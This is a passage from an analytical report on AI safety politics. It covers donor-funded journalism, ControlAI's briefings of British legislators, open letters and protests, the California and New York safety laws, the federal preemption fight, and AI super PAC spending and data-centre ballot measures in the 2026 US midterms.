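But a firewall only stops donors from interfering with a story, and they can still influence which stories get written. If a donor pays for 20 reporters to investigate AI companies and nobody pays for 20 to cover AI in hospitals, readers will see more about misconduct and less about medicine, even if every article is accurate and no donor interferes. Agenda-setting works through the amount of attention a subject gets. According to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026), Tarbell's reporting grants in 2026 favoured six subjects: leading AI companies,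 policy and politics, explainers, governments and militaries, effects on labour, and China. All six deserve coverage, but they don't include medical research, the area where Americans are most hopeful about AI.

Defenders can answer that advertisers, readers' tastes and access to company executives affect what any newsroom covers, and that AI companies have far more money and publicity staff than Tarbell does. Donor-funded investigations may correct a bias as well as create one. Ida Tarbell herself was not neutral, because Rockefeller's methods had hurt her father's oil business, but readers could judge her work by the documents she published.

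OpenAI funds journalism too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, writes that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, more than any other company. That is almost exactly what Tarbell has received from all its donors. Tofel thinks newsrooms can accept the money but should remember that OpenAI probably regards it as marketing and hopes it will weaken the case for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced further support, starting with two American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026).

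Much of that money helps journalists use AI, whereas Tarbell's pays them to report on it. OpenAI's influence on coverage is therefore less direct, though a newsroom that depends on the company may still hesitate to investigate it. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) ends with a disclosure that OpenAI has helped fund Axios's expansion into several cities. OpenAI went further when it bought TBPN, a technology talk show. OpenAI promised TBPN control over its guests and content, but the show reports to OpenAI's head of communications. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* calls this arrangement contradictory, since OpenAI pays the staff and can replace them.

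Tofel proposes naming the original source of the money on both sides, not only the organisation that passed it on. He worries less about wealthy individuals than about companies, because he expects there to be many individuals with different motives. That is a reasonable hope for journalism as a whole, but Tarbell still gets nearly 90% of its money from one source.

Tani advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view, at a time when few people trust the media. This concern matters to donors too, because reporting changes people's minds only if they believe it, and a story that opponents can dismiss as paid advocacy may persuade nobody new.

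### Reporting and campaigning

Reporters and campaigners can both tell the truth about an AI company, but they decide what to publish differently. A reporter asks whether something is true and whether readers would want to know it, while a campaigner also asks whether publishing it will help the cause. If a reporter learned that a popular safety bill would miss the most dangerous models, she should publish that, even in the week before the vote. A campaigner for the bill would probably try to get it amended quietly.

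The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is campaigning in this sense, because it selects themes by how strongly people respond. This is fine as long as the themes are true and the audience knows who is talking. A newspaper that chose its front page this way would mislead its readers about what had happened that day.

Tarbell hasn't always kept journalism and campaigning apart in describing itself. It stresses its independence to the public, but in a recruitment notice for effective altruists, members of a movement that has long worried about AI, it wrote that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That could just mean that reporting on a bill draws attention to it. But if Tarbell hires reporters in order to promote particular proposals, it has started campaigning, and donors who want the public to trust its work should want it to drop that aim.

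Journalists can probably do most for safety by telling voters what their representatives have done. This would give voters the link between harm and politician that Arnold thought they need. In 2010, James Snyder and David Strömberg measured the effect of local coverage by comparing American congressional districts whose borders matched a newspaper's readership with districts that papers had less reason to cover. In the poorly covered districts, voters knew less about their representative, who was less likely to testify at hearings or vote against the party. A local reporter could cover how a member of Congress voted on AI audits and who donated to that member, which would give worried readers something specific to act on without telling them which way to vote.

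## How do advocates press lawmakers between elections?

Lawmakers make most decisions about AI when no election is near, so advocates also try to persuade them directly. They hold private briefings, publish open letters, march, and bring bereaved parents to hearings. In 2025 they helped win safety laws in California and New York and defeat a federal plan to block such laws. But both laws mainly require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and neither limits how fast the companies develop AI.

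### Private briefings in Britain

ControlAI has run the best-documented briefing campaign. From late 2024, its staff asked to meet members of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then asked each legislator to sign a short statement. Signatories call superintelligence a danger to national and global security and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

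In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 first briefings by February 2026, 14 of them only to legislators' staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment co-written by lgonza, reports that 125 legislators had signed by 5 May. About 46 of them were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Among legislators who had a meeting and weren't already supporters, just under half signed afterwards.

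About three people worked on the campaign full time for 16 months, or roughly eight working days per signature, not counting help from ControlAI's other staff. The assessment compares this effort favourably with eight other British campaigns, but its writers declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

According to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), most of the legislators knew little about AI, and the most useful evidence was the list of signatories to a 2023 statement. The one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed it, and legislators who might have dismissed a campaigner's warning took it more seriously from the people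 building the technology. Press cuttings and polls helped convince them that voters cared. Staff also pointed out that drugs, bridges and aircraft must meet safety standards before the public uses them.

ControlAI believes that support began to spread by itself after 40 to 50 legislators had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues. But the published totals show growth slowing, from about eight signatures a month up to January 2026, when the campaign had just over 110, to about five a month from then until May. It may have slowed because ControlAI was running out of easy recruits, or because staff had started asking for a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to get legislators to support.

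Signing a statement is also a weak commitment. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, was the only sitting legislator anywhere to sign a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that, a year after calling himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, he said he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. Companies can brief legislators too. After months of talking with IBM and its allies, another member of Congress said that more of his colleagues were questioning the danger.

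In Britain the signatures led to some action in Parliament. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without government support.

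Supporters of the campaign don't necessarily want less AI. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads it in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

ControlAI has had far less access to the ministers who decide government policy than to ordinary legislators. Official records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and lgonza found about one with ControlAI. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign is an example of what more public pressure can do. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began.

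ControlAI also has a mailing list, but it has mattered less than the meetings. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which, according to the assessment, produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 emails at best. Messages from constituents can work much better. In an experiment published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly selected Michigan state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But the callers wanted a vote on a particular bill that no powerful industry opposed, while ControlAI's subscribers were raising an unfamiliar danger.

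### Open letters

Open letters on AI have attracted many famous signatories, but the companies they were aimed at have carried on developing it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition instead. It had over 50,000 signatures within weeks, including five from Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

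One of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, "strong public buy-in", gives the public a veto over superintelligence even if scientists declare it safe. But the statement doesn't define "strong" or name anyone to measure it, and poll results on superintelligence vary widely depending on the choices offered. A company could also try to meet the condition by advertising. The condition would work better as law if it specified a procedure, such as a referendum or a vote in Congress.

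Within a year, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The statement may have helped by making a ban respectable, but ControlAI was already lobbying for one, and the summer's AI incidents gave legislators other reasons to act. The one-sentence statement of 2023 was more clearly useful, because campaigners were still showing its list of signatories to legislators two years later.

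In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a letter against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and published it the day before the company's shares began trading. The letter accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, but that the share sale had still raised more than $81 billion, the most in history.

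The statement's signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Such a broad group gets attention, but it can't agree on a law. In the statement, they accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Verdon's followers could take this to mean that Anthropic wants too many rules, but according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. A legislator who read the statement would learn that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but not what they want Congress to do.

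### Street protest

AI safety campaigners used to work mostly out of public view, in companies, think tanks and government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some have since turned to protests and hunger strikes. The best-known protest group is PauseAI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful systems.

Protests about AI are still small for an issue that worries most of the public. In September 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. On 5 December, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull the Plug led hundreds through London (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The London marchers were protesting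 against data centre expansion as well as calling for AI regulation, so not all of them were there because of superintelligence.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of an AI protest on public opinion or on a vote. The closest evidence, from climate protests, is mixed. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for climate policies didn't fall. The survey had no comparison group that was unaware of the protest, so other news could have caused the small rise. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes experiments in which people considered disruptive protesters more immoral than moderate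 ones and supported the disruptive group less.

Together these results suggest that a blockade could damage PauseAI while helping ControlAI. That would be useful to the cause as a whole but less so to PauseAI, whose members also lobby. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that members at the group's 2026 conference made protest signs, trained for meetings with politicians and then held some of those meetings. A march may matter more for recruiting volunteers than for changing opinions.

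European protest campaigns against genetically modified crops contributed to an unofficial EU halt on new approvals from 1998 to 2004. *Go Mobilize?* draws lessons from those campaigns and concludes that AI protesters face a harder task because they lack political allies. They have gained allies since the first AI protests in 2023, as the support for Sobel's bill shows. But supermarkets also helped the crop campaigners by removing the products when customers objected, and AI protesters have no equally simple way to put commercial pressure on developers.

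### Parents and workers

Parents have won laws faster than campaigners against extinction, though on narrower subjects. In September 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia spoke to a Senate subcommittee about their teenage sons, who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Six weeks later, a Republican and a Democratic senator who had heard them introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from children. In October 2025, Governor Newsom of California signed a bill on companion chatbots that Garcia had campaigned for. The law requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

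The parents could name a product, a company and a victim, so legislators could easily see what a law should address. Even so, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom thought it might in effect ban children from using chatbots at all.

Workers have had mixed results. Tennessee's musicians got a law against AI imitations of their voices, which the legislature passed unanimously in March 2024. The Teamsters union persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. Record companies also wanted the Tennessee law, while the truck drivers were opposing an industry that Newsom wanted to keep in California.

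People who have worked for AI companies have a different kind of influence because they have seen unreleased systems. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, asked the Senate to protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 gave some of them that protection a year later. In September 2026 staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

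### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a general AI safety law, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut a model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

The bill became weaker before it reached the governor. In August 2024 its author, Scott Wiener, accepted several changes Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had caused harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress.

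The California legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, and most Californians backed it in polls that described it fairly. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, so it would not cover smaller models used in risky settings. He also agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

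The experts' final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers publish their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along those lines. It requires developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but largely lets them decide what the plan contains. It dropped the vetoed bill's duty to withhold dangerous models, its annual audits and its shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, noting that the leading companies already did much of what it required. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

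New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul spent months negotiating changes while technology companies lobbied her. In December more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged, but she signed it on condition that the legislature bring it much closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after changes (law) |
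|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York kept the shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added a state office to oversee developers, but its fines are a tenth of what the legislature had passed. Both states apply their main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

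Public support doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other, since nothing suggests that Californians became much keener on AI safety laws between 2024 and 2025. The bill and the companies' response did change. Public support probably mattered earlier, by giving legislators a reason to keep trying and making it awkward for Newsom to veto SB 1047 without promising something in its place.

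### The fight over preemption

The two laws might not exist if Congress had acted differently in the summer of 2025. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't comply with 50 different sets of rules and that the burden would help China. Opponents objected that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the ones it would block.

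The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted against it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

In the Senate, the bill could pass with a simple majority only if everything in it affected the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money for broadband, so that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing funds. By then a large coalition opposed it, for many different reasons:

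- **State officials** wanted to keep their powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators.
- **Children's groups** feared losing state laws on chatbots and social media.
- **Unions and musicians** wanted to protect state laws on jobs and on imitations of artists' voices.
- **Populist conservatives** such as Steve Bannon saw the clause as a gift to big technology companies.
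- **AI safety groups** wanted states to be free to pass bills like the RAISE Act.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the key senator because the clause threatened her state's new law for musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. Her allies warned that the exceptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal on 30 June. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

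That result makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause because he had already lost. With all 47 Democrats and their allies opposed, the coalition needed only four of the 53 Republicans. Once it had them, the other Republicans had no reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to fail.

Voters opposed the clause by about three to one in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, but few can have been following one paragraph in a bill of almost a thousand pages, so the coalition tracked it for them. Stopping one clause was also easier than passing a federal safety law, which requires majorities in both houses and the president's signature.

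In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to revive preemption by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed again. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House published an outline of a preemption law, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

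### Did lawmakers follow the public?

A sceptic could explain all these events with hardly any mention of the public. Experts designed SB 53, and Newsom signed it after a leading company had endorsed it. Governors and attorneys general fought preemption to protect their own powers. British legislators signed ControlAI's statement after a private meeting, not in response to voters. One petition on superintelligence on the UK Parliament website had 63 signatures in June 2026, of the 10,000 needed for a government response. Party leaders mattered too, since most Republicans in Congress went along with preemption until a few of their colleagues refused.

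Lawmakers can respond to public opinion without a public campaign if someone tells them what it is. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008. They polled voters in each state House district about a spending proposal and sent the results to a random half of the representatives. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI also uses polls in its briefings to tell lawmakers what the public thinks, although a national poll is less persuasive than one from a legislator's own district.

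Public opinion also has less influence on a law's details than on whether it passes. A voter may want AI companies to face safety rules without having a view on whether a fine should be $1 million or $10 million. Companies care a great deal about the difference and have the lawyers to argue over each clause. California and New York both passed safety laws, but the provisions that would have cost developers most were gone by the time the governors signed them.

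## What did the 2026 US midterm elections show?

In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and the AI industry's largest political group lost nearly every close race it entered. On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The ballot measures are good evidence that many people don't want data centres near them. The congressional results are much weaker evidence of what voters think about AI, because Republicans lost almost everywhere, whatever their views on AI.

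### Who spent money?

Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, wants light regulation and one national law that would override state laws on AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, who together gave $25 million. The group had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

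Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Such a group builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who want strict rules and gives money to friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The fund can also influence politicians it never targets, if they change their positions to avoid its opposition.

Leading the Future struggled before the elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the latest quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an employee of Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving. Much of the group's later spending went to candidates almost certain to win. It even spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill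 Switch Act.

Public First, the network that Brad Carson leads, wants both parties to support binding rules for the leading developers. It had one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, which would have to follow those rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and Anthropic researchers gave to the network's super PACs.

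The campaign was therefore partly a contest between people at OpenAI and people at Anthropic. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but part of that industry had paid for Public First's campaign.

Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which Gage calls populist, object less to the technology than to the people who control it. They mostly attacked candidates rather than promoting them, because they want to make the industry's money so unpopular that it hurts any candidate who benefits from it. Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors funded them. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. By mid-October, Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in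 spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

### How much did they spend?

Published totals differ because they count different things. Transformer's tracker counts AI-focused super PACs' independent expenditures, the money they spend urging people to vote for or against a candidate. Super PACs must report this spending to the Federal Election Commission. By 6 November it totaled $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from industry groups and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups.

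These counts are approximate. Three weeks earlier, Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending alone at $28.4 million, slightly more than the tracker later showed for the whole industry side. Another tracker, Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, showed $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Public First says it spent $63 million, which is more than Transformer's tracker records for all the safety and populist groups together. Its figure must include spending that doesn't count as a group's own independent expenditures, and Bloomberg's total of $110 million probably does too. For example, a nonprofit can pay for advertisements about AI that don't ask people to vote for or against a candidate. A super PAC can also give money to another committee, as Public First did when it gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills.

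GZERO Media reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million, but by mid-October its recorded spending and remaining cash totaled only about $50 million. Either much of the $125 million had been pledged but not received, or the group spent it on things the trackers leave out, such as staff and state campaigns.

The largest total, $250 million, comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and combines AI with cryptocurrency. White found that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That is a poor record, but it can't show how voters felt about AI money in particular.

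Supporters of stricter rules outspent the industry groups by about 60%, according to the tracker's figures. Mancur Olson's theory would predict the reverse, since companies have more at stake than any individual voter. Public First could compete because an AI company and its wealthy employees paid for much of its work, so its budget is poor evidence of public demand for safety.

### Alex Bores in New York

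The two large networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Stan puts the total spent on him slightly higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

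Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. This was more likely to turn Democrats against him than arguing for lighter rules on AI companies. A super PAC can punish a politician for a position on AI with ads that don't mention AI.

In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress but hadn't gained an ally. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. Since both leading candidates favoured AI safety, the result can't show whether Democrats in the district would choose a candidate because of it.

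The race may still have influenced politicians elsewhere. A legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but also that the other side might spend $15 million in reply.

After the primaries, the industry's super PACs became more cautious. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

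### "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on her, according to press reports, although Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. Graham's Democratic opponent, a doctor named Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

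Andrews's advertisements presented Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting a data centre than reducing living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Andrews won, and promised in her victory speech that local people would make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies" (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026).

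This is one of the Senate races most likely to have been decided by AI, if any were. Andrews made data centres central to her campaign, and the industry's money gave her a reason to link Graham to them. But her advertisements also linked Graham to Trump and to the cost of living, so a voter angry about either had reason to vote for her without caring about AI. Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas, two other states long considered out of their reach, and some of what helped them there probably helped Andrews too.

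### What candidates said about AI

Many candidates raised the issue of AI in their own advertising. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress or governor. Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, just behind foreign policy. The advertisements often criticised Republicans for supporting a bill that, according to the Democrats, gave data-centre developers $80 billion in tax breaks.

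Republicans also used the issue. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of the advertisements that Hashim and colleagues describe are about money, power and data centres. One exception, in Montana, featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

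It is unclear whether advertising about data centres won votes. Democrats who advertised prominently about them tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The magazine's explanation is that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so a Democrat couldn't stand out by opposing them. Consistent with this, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the elections approached.

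Alternatively, Democrats in difficult seats may have been more willing to try a new issue. Their weaker results would then reflect the seats rather than the advertisements. A fair test would compare similar districts, or show the advertisement to randomly chosen voters and not to others.

### The vote on data centres

The 41 local measures asked voters about data centres directly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, breaks down the results:

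- Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them.
- They rejected 13 proposals that would have supported or helped construction.
- In Harwood, North Dakota, they rejected a proposed review requirement that would have covered data centres and other developments.

The local rules varied in strictness. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions that large data centres must meet to get tax breaks.

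Voter confusion doesn't easily explain this pattern. People who don't understand a ballot question often vote no, while people who don't understand a survey question tend to say yes. Here voters approved restrictions and rejected construction, so most probably knew what they were choosing. Even Harwood's vote may not have been in favour of data centres, since the rule would have affected other building projects too.

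The 41 places are not a random sample of the country. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio, and a measure usually reaches the ballot because residents or officials are already arguing about a project. A town that badly needs jobs or tax revenue might vote differently. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that some areas want the investment, and he warned against treating local opposition as support for a national ban.

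Opposition in those places crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the same discussion that the areas restricting data centres didn't differ much in their party leanings. That is unusual in American politics and fits the weak link between party and general concern about AI.

People opposed data centres only partly because of AI. They also worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether the buildings would increase surveillance. When moderators explained that data centres support services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a proxy for larger arguments about the future, including inequality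 and the power of technology billionaires.

The ballot measures on data centres show that people will vote against part of the AI industry when they can vote on it separately, whereas in a congressional race they have to weigh it against everything else. But a vote against a data centre is not a vote against superintelligence, because someone could want the most powerful AI possible and still object to a noisy building next to their house.

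### What did voters give as their reasons?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue.

Other polls make the order of priorities clearer. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, had 3,000 midterm voters choose the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. The leading answers were:

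| Issue | Share placing it in their top five |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 60% |
| Jobs and the economy | 39% |
| Health care | 34% |
| Social Security and Medicare | 33% |
| Corruption in government | 33% |
| Immigration and ICE | 30% |

Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found after the elections that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Much of the gap between 56% and 1% probably comes from how the question was asked, as it did in polls before the elections.

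The 56% doesn't show how many people voted differently because of AI. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres could truthfully call them a major factor in their vote even if they would have voted Democratic anyway. To measure that, an exit poll would have to ask people how they would have voted if AI hadn't been an issue, and many wouldn't know.

In the CBS News results, most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Their dislike of data centres wasn't strong enough to outweigh party loyalty.

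A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The survey by Xu and colleagues asked which party was more focused on various issues, and Democrats led by similar margins on health care (21 points) and the cost of living (20 points). The questions differed, but Democrats were ahead on so many subjects that their lead on data centres may have been part of a general preference for them.

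### Reading the results of a landslide

The Democrats won a very large victory. The morning after the elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the party might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. A victory that large makes groups look powerful if they supported Democrats and weak if they supported Republicans, even if they didn't change any votes.

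Of the candidates Gage names as supported by Public First, all four Democrats won, including Wiener, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The table adds the industry side's races outside safe seats. It includes three Republican Senate candidates supported by another pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future.

| Who supported the candidate | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
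|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

Public First's candidates won five of nine races and the industry groups' candidates won one of seven, mainly because Public First supported more Democrats. Within each party, the two sides did about equally well, and the difference between one Republican winner and none could easily be chance. The overall results therefore don't show a clear victory for AI safety.

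In Florida's 25th district, the usual pairing was reversed. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. This is what one would expect if party mattered far more than which AI group paid for advertisements, though one race can't settle the question.

The populist groups have the most impressive record. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their general-election targets, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Suppose each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway. A group that did nothing but name them would have had a perfect record with probability

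0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or about two chances in five. The true probability would be higher still, because a national swing makes candidates of the same party lose together.

The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost his seat in California. A swing towards Democrats can't explain his defeat, so it is better evidence of Guardrails Alliance's influence than the group's four victories over Republicans. But he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. A swing can't explain Wiener's victory either, since his main opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat. Public First's money may have helped him win, or he might have won without it.

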